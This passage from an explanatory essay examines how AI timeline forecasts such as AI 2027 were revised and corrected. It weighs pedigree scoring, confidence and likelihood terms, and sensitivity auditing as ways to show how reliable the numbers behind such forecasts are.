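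The uplift method can be done by hand. It assumes that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate. In August Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028.

| Present uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Wait until uplift reaches 20 |
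|---|---|---|
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 3.5 months | 9 months |
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | 21 months |
| 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR study | 5 months | 44 months |

The spread is almost three years, and most of it comes from uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today. Researchers can at least try to measure that, so the new method improves on guessing how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

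All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. It is a weak reason, because the methods differ only in how they set the level of capability at which an automated coder arrives. The forecasters also chose the inputs, and the AI Futures Project admits in a footnote that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

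The August update also settled whether the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. The model's supplementary materials had implied that they did, but some of the team had been assuming that they didn't. From then on, every forecast assumed that AI would advance as fast as technically feasible. This makes the forecasts easier to compare with each other but harder to score, because a missed date won't count against the forecaster if companies or governments slow development.

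### The return to 2027

On 5 November METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which would put progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. This milestone comes after the automated coder, so their forecast changed more than the dates alone suggest.

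| Date of forecast | Source | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Time-horizon model, Lifland's inputs | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| After the corrections of 2025 | Same model and forecaster | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
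| November 2026 | All authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The model had not predicted this. In August, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive, it had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. The team looked for the cause but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. It relied instead on several short extrapolations. Most pointed to the second half of 2027, and one pointed to mid-2028.

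It also kept the old model and selected only the simulation runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027, only three months away. When the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. This is a legitimate way to bring new evidence into a simulation, but it is risky here because more than 96% of the runs had failed to reach the observed speed. If a structural fault in the model made that speed look so unlikely, the few remaining runs share the fault.

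The team published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors and asked for corrections. But the most important input is secret, so outsiders can't examine it the way titotal examined the code, and the open code is less useful for finding mistakes. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence the company removed from the public report was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and is herself alarmed, agreed that the debate needs far more and better concrete evidence.

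In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asked why people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress for months. If he is right, part of the November change was a late correction of the forecasters' earlier caution.

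In the same month, Naam compared forecasts with real work and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He used data from OpenAI and Google and very little from Anthropic, which had released less detail, so the two sides were partly looking at different companies. They were also measuring different things, and progress can speed up on well-specified tests while staying slow on messy work inside companies.

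### Whether the corrections reached readers

More than seven months after publication, the AI Futures Project added a note about the title year to its front page. The note links to the team's "latest forecasts", but after *AI 2040* came out in July 2026, the link still led to forecasts dated January. A visitor who followed it would have missed the April update.

The AXRP podcast interview with Lifland also appeared after *AI 2040*. In it, he put Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder in 2029, though the team had already moved it to mid-2028. He warned that his figures might be a bit too late.

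News about the dates reached more people than news about the model. Newspapers covered the later forecast dates in January 2026, with mistakes that the AI Futures Project then tried to correct. In November, Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo saying that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all". Someone who saw only these reports would know that he had changed his mind twice, but probably not that the first change came mainly from repairing the model and the second from a report about one company. Someone who had watched a video in 2025 and then saw the November headline might reasonably think that nothing had changed.

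### The contrast with Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude has no code that could contain a bug. Its weakest step, going from effective compute to school grades, is too vague for anyone to find an error that would shift the forecast by nine months.

It isn't clear whether Aschenbrenner has ever published corrections to *Situational Awareness*. His November 2026 letter to investors contains new forecasts, but new forecasts don't necessarily explain what was wrong with the old ones. The *AI 2027* team's posts let an outsider work out how far each forecast moved and roughly why. This openness also makes the team look less reliable, because every change of mind is on record.

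### What a correct date would show

The original time-horizon model gave a chance of about 55% that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027, and the corrected model gave about 30%. If one does arrive by then, the original will have done better, but this would be only weak evidence for it, because the first probability is less than twice the second. Someone who had thought there was a 10% chance that the original was the better model should raise that to only about 17%, and would still know that its code didn't do what its makers had intended.

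The November evidence has the same limitation. The bug made AI speed up research too early in the simulation. METR now reports more speed-up than the team's later model predicted, but this does not show that the buggy version was right by accident. With Lifland's original central inputs, overall progress reaches 1.7 times its normal speed about 38% of the way to a superhuman coder with the bug, and about 61% of the way without it. Nobody can measure how far along that path AI systems are, so the reported speed-up fits both versions.

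A forecast can also come true for reasons that its model leaves out. The superexponential curve implied that growth in time horizons would speed up, and from 2024 it did. In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards the explanation that AI companies had begun using far more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Progress on other benchmarks sped up too, including some for which the theory behind the curve doesn't predict acceleration. If he was right, the faster growth was a one-off gain that would fade as companies ran out of room to scale up this training, and it matched the curve only by coincidence.

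If 2027 turns out to be the right year, much of the credit should go to Kokotajlo, who chose it by judgment before the published model existed. The model deserves credit only if its runs also correctly predicted the developments leading up to it, including time horizons, research speed and computing power. By December 2025, 80% time horizons had already grown more slowly than the original model's central inputs predicted.

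## Marking the quality of numbers with pedigree scores and confidence terms

The timelines supplement lists 15 minutes, 4.5 months and 10% in the same table, where they look equally reliable. METR measured the 15 minutes, Lifland and Jurkovic chose the 4.5 months from several conflicting trends, and they guessed the 10%. The next column gives their reasons, but someone who sees only a chart or a date won't read them. Scientists and intelligence agencies have developed several ways to attach this kind of information to the number itself.

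### The NUSAP notation

*The NUSAP Categories*, by the philosophers of science Funtowicz and Ravetz (1990), describes a notation for numbers that scientists give to policymakers. The notation is named after the five things it records.

| Part | What it records | Example: the first doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The figure | 4.5 |
| Unit | What the figure counts | Months |
| Spread | The range of error | 2.5 to 9 (80% range) |
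| Assessment | An expert's overall judgment of reliability | Rough estimate from trends that disagree |
| Pedigree | A score for how people arrived at the figure | 0.44 out of 1 (worked out below) |

Scientists already report a numeral and a unit, and often a spread. A pedigree score also rates the quality of the number, which the spread can't show. In April 2025 the supplement gave no range for the 10%, so anyone judging by spread alone would have thought it one of the most exact inputs in the model.

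Analysts score pedigree with a matrix. *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, by van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, uses the one below for data on air pollution. "Proxy" means how closely what was measured matches what the model requires as input.

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Large sample, measured directly | Best available | Independent measurements of the same thing |
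| 3 | Good fit | Small sample, measured directly | Reliable and widely accepted | Independent measurements of something closely related |
| 2 | Well correlated | Modelled or derived data | Acceptable, but experts disagree about its reliability | Measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess | Preliminary | Weak or indirect |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No visible rigour | None |

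Their simplest case was a Dutch estimate that paint gave off 52 kilotonnes of volatile organic compounds, a type of air pollutant, in 1998. When they ran a Monte Carlo simulation with ranges from expert interviews, 95% of the results fell within 15% of that figure, which made the estimate look reliable.

The pedigree scores were less reassuring. National paint sales scored 0.7 or 0.8 out of 1 because a trade body had collected good statistics. But nobody had measured the average share of these compounds in imported paint. That input scored 1 for proxy, 2 for empirical basis, 1.5 for method and 0 for validation, which gave it an overall score of about 0.3 out of 1. It also had a large effect on the result, so van der Sluijs and colleagues called it the most problematic input. The Dutch authorities would have learned more from testing some imported paint than from improving the sales statistics.

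The same researchers applied the method to TIMER, an energy model with about 300 variables that had contributed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's emissions scenarios. They varied the inputs from 50% to 150% of their normal values to see which affected projected emissions. At a workshop, 19 experts then discussed and scored 39 parameters. Three came close to combining a large influence with a weak pedigree: the population scenario, how economies shift between industries, and how fast energy efficiency improves without any policy. Keepin had to search for such inputs himself when he examined the IIASA energy scenarios in the early 1980s.

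They also warned that a weakly founded input may seem unimportant only because the modellers represented it badly. It might have more influence in a better version of the model.

A later article by Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues (2005), *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment*, reported four case studies and concluded that the NUSAP method works for complex models as well as simple ones. The Netherlands had a particular reason to be interested, because in 1999 a statistician at the national environmental institute had accused the institute in a newspaper of relying too much on computer models and too little on measurements. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, includes NUSAP in its guidance on uncertainty.

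### Three inputs of the AI 2027 model

The matrix can also be applied to the time-horizon model as it stood in April 2025. The scores below are illustrative, and in a proper exercise several experts would argue over each one.

| Input | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Strength (average ÷ 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting time horizon: 15 minutes | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.56 |
| First doubling time: 4.5 months | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.44 |
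| Shortening of each doubling: 10% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

The starting time horizon gets a 3 for proxy because the model needs an 80% time horizon on METR's tasks, and METR measured almost exactly that. Real work is messier than those tasks, but Lifland allowed for the difference when he set the threshold for a superhuman coder, so it shouldn't also lower this score. METR tested the AI system directly, though on a limited set of tasks. The scores for method and validation are lower because the method was only weeks old and no other group had repeated the measurement.

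The doubling time is further from direct measurement. METR's main trend was for 50% time horizons, and the fastest trend that Lifland and Jurkovic considered came from a different set of coding tasks. They weighed the trends by judgment. The trends provide some check on one another, but the check isn't independent because Lifland and Jurkovic used all of them to choose the number.

The closest thing to a measurement behind the 10% was the apparent speed-up in 2024, which could have been temporary. The supplement also relied on an intuition that people find two-month tasks only a little harder than one-month tasks, but that the difference between one-day and two-day tasks is bigger. It didn't derive 10% from either, and the forecasters hadn't run a backcast before publishing. Later data didn't clearly support the number. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the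 AI safety research group Redwood Research, found that steady doubling still fitted fairly well and predicted that accelerating growth would make little difference before 80% time horizons reached a month.

The second part of the exercise is to measure how much each input changes the date. These figures use the simplified superexponential curve and Lifland's ten-year threshold, and leave out the simulation's other steps.

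| Input | Values tried | Months to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting time horizon | 7.5 to 30 minutes | 38 to 36 |
| First doubling time | 2.5 to 9 months | 21 to 74 |
| Shortening of each doubling | 0% to 15% | 73 to 28 |

On a chart with influence on the vertical axis and pedigree weakening towards the right, the starting time horizon would be at the bottom, just left of centre. The doubling time would be at the top, near the middle. The shortening would be almost as high, but far to the right, in the area where van der Sluijs and colleagues place the most dangerous inputs.

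A sensitivity analysis, which measures only how much each input affects the result, would have ranked the doubling time as the biggest problem. But researchers can improve that estimate by testing more AI systems. In early 2026, after METR had done so, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months. No similar measurement could have settled the 10% figure by then, because the curves had not yet diverged enough.

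A more generous scorer might add a point to each of the shortening's four scores, which would raise its strength to 0.38, still the lowest of the three. The TIMER workshop had a fifth criterion, theoretical understanding, and the arguments in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* would earn the shortening some credit on it. But those arguments are that doublings get easier at some point, and they give no reason to prefer 10% to 5%.

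The matrix is less suited to the choice of curve, which is an assumption rather than a quantity. For assumptions, van der Sluijs and colleagues used other criteria, scored from 0 to 2, such as whether other experts would assume the same thing and how many alternatives there were. titotal drew six defensible curves through the same data, so the superexponential curve would score 0 for alternatives.

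### Confidence and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses words instead of scores, on two scales. Its confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by considering how much good evidence there is (limited, medium or robust) and how far the evidence and the experts agree (low, medium or high). Its likelihood scale gives the probability of an outcome. For example, in its 2021 report the panel judged with high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely between 2.5°C and 4°C. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, while "high confidence" describes the evidence behind the range.

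In 1951 an American intelligence estimate said that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The current standard for American intelligence agencies, Intelligence Community Directive 203, ties each term for likelihood to a range of probabilities.

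| Term | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually or almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely, or almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

An event with a 60% chance is therefore "likely" to an intelligence analyst but not to a climate scientist. The directive also tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them, whereas the IPCC often does so.

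Lifland's original time-horizon model gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and the corrected one gave about 30%. In the directive's terms, the forecast moved from the border between "roughly even chance" and "likely" to "unlikely". Both forecasts would probably rate low or very low on the IPCC's confidence scale, because the evidence was limited and experts disagreed. That label would have warned readers in April 2025, and it would still have applied after the corrections.

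### Whether readers understand the terms

Official definitions of probability terms help only if readers follow them. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked 223 volunteers what probabilities they thought 13 sentences from an IPCC report were meant to convey. The answers differed significantly from the official definitions, even among volunteers who could look them up. The volunteers' views on climate change also affected how they read the terms.

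Budescu and colleagues repeated the test in 2014 with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

Putting a probability into words can also lose information. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to match common verbal terms, including those used by the intelligence agencies, and found that this made the forecasts less accurate.

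Forecasters should therefore give the probability as a number. But these studies tested terms for likelihood, so they don't show whether readers would understand "low confidence" or a pedigree score.

### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Forecasters may worry that admitting how uncertain a number is will lead readers to dismiss it. Lifland had this worry about adding a warning to the timelines supplement. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments with 5,780 people.

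In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text estimated that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Some participants also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

| What participants saw | Trust in the number (1 to 7) | Trust in the writers (1 to 7) |
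|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Estimate and range | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Estimate and verbal warning | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the source. A verbal warning lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21. The pattern was similar for immigration figures, regardless of people's views on immigration.

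They also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain than those who saw only "3.9%", but trusted it just as much.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) reached similar conclusions about COVID-19 figures in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*. In an international experiment with 10,519 people, showing a numerical range with a figure slightly lowered trust in the figure but did not change trust in its source.

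These results should reassure a statistics office, whose numbers usually deserve trust, but they are less reassuring for readers of AI scenarios. Readers ought to trust a date less if it depends mostly on guesses, and giving a range may not lower their trust. In another experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers might therefore react to "2025 to 2039" much as they would to a range of three years, at least if they have nothing to compare it with. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't make people see the number as more uncertain.

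In the experiments, the verbal warning lowered trust more than the numerical range did. The team later added a similar warning to the timelines supplement, in a note about intuitive judgment. That note may do more than the supplement's ranges to keep readers from trusting the dates too much, although the experiments mostly concerned official statistics rather than forecasts of new technology.

### What AI forecasters do now

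The AI Futures Project marks the quality of its numbers mainly by printing a model's output beside an all-things-considered forecast. In the April 2025 supplement, Lifland's own forecast appeared below the results of his two models. Its median was later than either model's, and its 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. The supplement explained this forecast only briefly, as an adjustment for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy.

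The AI Futures Project gave fuller reasons with its December 2025 model. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder later, and he also moved the date by which he was 90% sure it would arrive, from 2062 to 2085. He made a smaller adjustment for unknown mistakes than in April because the team had tested the new model better.

The gap between the two forecasts shows which way a forecaster thinks the model is wrong, but not how much he trusts it. Kokotajlo kept his model's median despite doubting the model, and he trusted it even less on how quickly superintelligence would follow than on when coding would be automated. A reader could learn this only from the text, since both forecasts appeared as the same kind of curve.

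Forecasters sometimes describe the quality of their evidence in words. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported that their dates had hardly changed but that they felt "somewhat more confident" because the modelling and evidence had improved. Readers could not tell how much they had improved. A pedigree score is meant to record this sort of change, in which the support for a number improves but the number stays the same.

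Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%. It adds in brackets that such guesses are "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that the forecaster might well give a different number after thinking again. This caveat is useful, but anyone who quotes the 30% can easily leave it out.

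The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious. It describes gaps in the evidence and treats a slowdown, steady progress and faster progress as all plausible before 2030. People often compare it to the IPCC's reports, but it doesn't seem to use a graded confidence scale like theirs. Without one, a policymaker has to read the discussion of each risk to learn which claims rest on experiments and which on expert opinion.

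### Whether pedigree scores add authority of their own

A critic could say that pedigree scores make the original problem worse, because somebody has to make them up too. Zhang and Schwarz's experiments suggest that the precision of a strength of 0.13 could make the scorer seem better informed. Averaging the scores may not mean much, because nobody has shown that the step from crude speculation to an educated guess is as large as the step from a small sample to a large one. A team that scores its own model also has a reason to be generous.

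Van der Sluijs and colleagues accept that scoring takes judgment, but they use the matrix to make it less arbitrary, since each score stands for a description that someone can dispute. A forecaster who objects to a 0 for validation can respond with a backcast. After a discussion, the experts in the TIMER workshop each gave their own scores instead of agreeing on one, and the published diagrams show the highest and lowest. If Jurkovic gave the 10% a 2 for method and titotal gave it a 0, readers would learn more from seeing both scores than from a single score of 1.

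Averaging scores across a whole model would do more harm. The three inputs above have an average strength of 0.38, which sounds middling, but the date depends heavily on one that scores close to zero. A team could also raise its average by adding well-measured inputs that hardly affect the result. Naming the weakest of the influential inputs and explaining in words what is wrong with it would be more honest.

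Nobody seems to have tested whether a pedigree score makes readers less likely to believe a weak forecast. Researchers could show people the same forecast date with a range, with a low score, or with a sentence saying that it depends mainly on a guess about how AI progress will speed up. Judging by van der Bles and colleagues' results, the sentence might work best, and readers would also be least likely to mistake it for a measurement.

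## Auditing models that inform policy

Pedigree scores can show that one of a model's inputs is a guess, but not what happens when several guesses are wrong together or whether the model addresses a question that matters. Analysts have a different check for each of these problems.

A sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's result. In sensitivity auditing, auditors also examine why the modellers built the model, what they left out, whose concerns they considered and how other people use the result. For the *AI 2027* timelines model, a sensitivity analysis would measure how far the predicted date depends on the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs. An audit would also cover the growth curves missing from the simulation and the graph on the website that the model did not produce.

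### Changing one input at a time

In the most common kind of sensitivity analysis, the analyst moves one input at a time to the ends of its range while keeping the others at their central values. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) shows how little of the input space this covers, using a geometric argument from *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010).

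Suppose a model has three inputs, each of which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Every combination is then a point in a cube with sides of length 1, and the central values are in the middle. Moving one input as far as it goes takes the analyst half a unit, to the middle of a face, but never to a corner. All the points she tries fit in a sphere of radius ½, which fills π/6 of the cube, or about 52%. With ten inputs, the cube and the sphere have ten dimensions, and the share is:

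π⁵ / (2¹⁰ × 5!) = 306 / 122,880 = 0.0025

The sphere therefore fills only about 0.25% of the cube. The rest of the cube lies towards the corners, where several inputs are far from their central values at once. The analyst explores even less than 0.25%, because they try only points along ten straight lines inside the sphere.

If the effects of the inputs add up, the analyst can work out the result for any untried combination of extreme values from the results she already has. The method misleads when inputs interact, as they do in the *AI 2027* time-horizon model. The figures below use the simplified growth curve and Lifland's ten-year threshold.

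| First doubling time | Shortening of each doubling | Months to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 10% | 37 |
| 9 months | 10% | 74 |
| 4.5 months | None | 73 |
| 9 months | None | 147 |

The slower first doubling alone adds 37 months, and removing the shortening alone adds 36. Adding both to the original figure gives 110 months, but the result with both changes made together is about three years longer than that.

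The starting point can mislead her too. If she kept the superexponential curve throughout, she would conclude that the threshold hardly matters, although it matters a lot with steady doubling.

A global analysis avoids this by varying all the inputs at once, usually at random over many runs. The analyst then divides the variance of the results, a measure of their spread, among the inputs. An input's share is the part of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst knew its true value. If the four combinations in the table are equally likely, the first doubling time accounts for 48% of the variance, the shortening for 47%, and their interaction for the other 5%.

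Saltelli and colleagues suggest that modellers still change one input at a time partly because the results are easier to interpret and the model is less likely to crash. Global analysis changes many inputs at once, and the crashes it causes make it good at finding bugs. They also suggest that an honest analysis may give a range too wide to please whoever commissioned the work. In the version of their review published in 2019, 42% of the highly cited papers they examined failed to explore the inputs properly.

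### The seven rules

*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012; published in a journal in 2013) sets out the rules of sensitivity auditing. The title comes from a novel by Alessandro Manzoni, in which a young man protests when a priest tries to confuse him with Latin. The paper complains that people sometimes use mathematical models in the same way. Two of its four authors, Silvio Funtowicz and Jeroen van der Sluijs, had also worked on pedigree scoring.

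1. Check for rhetorical uses of mathematics. A model should clarify a question, not hide it behind equations and computing power. In 1988 the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane made this complaint about IIASA, the institute whose energy scenarios Keepin had examined. He said its analysts fed the output of one unverified model into another.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including those that the modellers made early on and forgot. Reviewers found 35 in a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause about half an extra case of childhood leukaemia a year. The most important was that power lines cause leukaemia at all, which the ministry had asked the researchers to assume.
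3. Detect "garbage in, garbage out". Here this means that somebody has narrowed the input ranges to make a result look firm, or widened them to make it look useless. Auditors should also object to results with more digits than the evidence supports.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do. It is hard to rescue a conclusion after an outsider has shown that it depends on a doubtful input.
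5. Aim for transparency, so that outsiders can understand the analysis and repeat it.
6. Do the right sums, which is harder than doing the sums right. Analysts tend to study the uncertainties that are easiest to measure, like the drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. They may also leave out people whom the policy would harm.
7. Carry out a thorough global analysis of the main question. If the study has several scenarios, the choice of scenario should vary along with everything else.

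In *Sensitivity auditing*, Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) illustrate the fourth rule with Nicholas Stern, who used sensitivity analysis only after critics had attacked his climate estimates. They also acknowledge that the rules partly overlap.

### The 2020 manifesto

In June 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, *Nature* published a shorter set of principles by 22 authors, including the historian Theodore Porter. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer et al., 2020) tells modellers to mind assumptions, hubris, framing, consequences and unknowns.

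Minding the assumptions means varying every uncertain part of a model together, including its equations. When three of the authors did this with models of how much land farmers will irrigate in future, the estimates varied more than fivefold. Varying the equations partly answers Pindyck's complaint about simulations that keep one arbitrary equation in every run, although somebody still has to choose which equations to include.

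The warning about hubris concerns complexity. A model for a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, had 286 sub-models. According to the 2012 paper by Saltelli and colleagues, it assumed that water seeped down through the rock at no more than a millimetre a year, but later evidence suggested about three metres a year. The other sub-models could not make up for that error. Extra parameters often improve a model's fit to past data but worsen its predictions, which is a reason to doubt Lifland and Kokotajlo's preference for including every effect they think important.

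Saltelli and colleagues argue that no model's framing is neutral, because modellers choose what to count. Their warning about consequences is that a number with a crisp story can lead people to overlook other estimates. Their example is the prediction that Britain would have 510,000 COVID-19 deaths if it did nothing. The modellers' range was 410,000 to 550,000, and they had varied only one parameter to get it. The last principle is to admit ignorance, as the American epidemiologist Anthony Fauci did when a politician asked him a question and he replied that it had no numerical answer.

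Some professionals in the field criticised the manifesto. Saltelli told the Open University of Catalonia (UOC, 2020) that he had expected much more criticism, since many modellers are committed to building bigger models.

### Where analysts have used audits

The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) guides officials who assess the effects of proposed laws. It describes the one-at-a-time method as common but sometimes inaccurate or insufficient, and explains how to do a global analysis. It recommends extending this to a sensitivity audit when officials need to examine the framing more deeply, or when stakeholders disagree strongly about what the problem is, but it doesn't require an audit of every model. It also warns against "quantification at all costs". Lo Piano and colleagues report that SAPEA, a group of European academies that advises the Commission, also recommends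 auditing.

In one such exercise, researchers listed 30 steps and assumptions in a calculation of what a large nuclear accident would cost, and presented them to stakeholders. The stakeholders largely rejected the model as a guide to policy because they found its assumptions implausible or contentious, although the exercise did not give them a better estimate of the cost.

In another audit, Saltelli and Samuele Lo Piano applied the seven rules to a story much like the AI scenarios. A group of researchers wrote it in 2016, using figures from a model. In the story, a person in 2050 looks back on how a sustainable global food system came about. The researchers assumed that harvests would keep rising at a constant rate for decades, despite soil erosion and diminishing returns. They gave the projected decline in farmland to three digits, as 438 million hectares, although estimates of present farmland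 were uncertain by about 20%. They provided the model only on request and gave no ranges for their figures.

These audits show that the rules can expose weaknesses, but they are weaker evidence that auditing improves decisions. The people who developed the rules also carried out several of the audits.

### AI 2027 under the seven rules

Nobody seems to have published a full audit of *AI 2027*, and a panel of auditors might disagree with some of the verdicts below.

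The supplement for the April 2025 model displayed a curve that the simulation did not use, and the website had a graph that did not come from any model. Both made the forecast look closer to the data than it was, apparently through carelessness. The December 2025 announcement did better by describing many of the new model's inputs as intuitive guesses.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave a reason for each main input, which is more than Keepin found in the IIASA report. But they overlooked assumptions in the equations, such as the one that let a lasting boost to research speed up progress permanently. The search for those assumptions began only when Peter Johnson and titotal read the code.

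Lifland's range for the threshold was wide, running from one month to 1,200 years, but the superexponential curve removed most of that uncertainty. An auditor looking for bad inputs would have missed this if she had checked only the widths of the ranges. She would still have noticed that the 10% shortening had no range and that the story named the month in which the superhuman coder arrives.

The team failed to find the sensitive assumptions before its critics did. It had not run a backcast, and it had tested the ceiling on RE-Bench scores only at values that let AI systems pass the mark. To its credit, it paid bounties to people who looked for faults, but the date was public by then. It tested the December model more thoroughly before release.

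The team met the transparency rule better than the others. It published its code, reported how much each round of corrections had moved the dates, and later built a website where readers could change the parameters. It also had lapses, including a revision in May 2025 that it did not announce. The forecast of November 2026 is a more serious exception, because it relies on evidence that Anthropic kept out of METR's public report.

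It is harder to judge whether the team modeled the right quantities. The timelines model estimates when AI will automate coding, a subject on which METR has measurements. The story's worst outcome also depends on what the AIs want and how governments react, where there is much less to measure. Critics also focused on the more measurable part, and Lifland noticed that much of the best criticism concerned the timelines model. A government may also care less about the date than about which policies would work whether the date is 2027 or 2040, and the model wasn't built to identify those policies.

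The Monte Carlo simulation varied the inputs together and mixed several growth curves, so it was a better uncertainty analysis than many in the scientific literature. But a spread of dates doesn't show which inputs cause it, and the mix left out the slower accelerating curve that titotal had fitted to the data. The later website makes it easy to repeat the mistake of changing one input at a time. A reader who changes only the growth curve won't see that a faster current trend would cancel most of the delay.

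### Situational Awareness under the same rules

Changing one input at a time works well on Aschenbrenner's count because the count adds orders of magnitude together. If computing power and algorithms each improve by between 0.3 and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, instead of 0.5, the total over four years is between 2.4 and 5.6 orders of magnitude, or about 250-fold to 400,000-fold. The count is very transparent because a reader can check this arithmetic by hand.

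It does worse on rhetoric and assumptions. The chart puts school levels beside a line of effective compute, and no sensitivity analysis can establish that a factor of 10,000 separates a smart high-schooler from AGI. The condensed version also has no yearly figure for unhobbling, so the sum leaves out an uncertain part of the argument.

An auditor would also ask about the modeller's interests. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) suggests that journals and government agencies could require modellers to discuss a model's purpose and funding, along with its assumptions. Aschenbrenner already had investors for an AGI fund when he published his essays. That gave readers a reason to want his count checked by someone with no financial stake in the outcome, though it doesn't make the count wrong.

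### Objections to auditing

Audits take time, and the European Commission acknowledges that even a sensitivity analysis may need extra computing power, staff and money. It also notes that large models can be too slow to run thousands of times. The *AI 2027* model already ran many times in its simulation, so computing power was not a serious obstacle. Choosing defensible ranges and finding outsiders to challenge the framing is harder, and the team had put only a small fraction of its effort into the timelines model. The Commission says the effort put into an audit should match what is at stake. By that standard, a forecast meant to influence governments deserved a fuller check than a blog post would, although the team couldn't have known how many people it would reach.

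A worse danger is that people will use audits to manufacture doubt. Saltelli and colleagues describe how tobacco companies exaggerated the uncertainty about the harms of smoking, and how industry did the same to resist stricter limits on exposure to beryllium, a toxic metal. In 2006, critics of a White House proposal on risk assessment thought it would slow regulators down in the name of transparency. A company that opposed AI regulation could likewise demand audit after audit of every forecast of danger.

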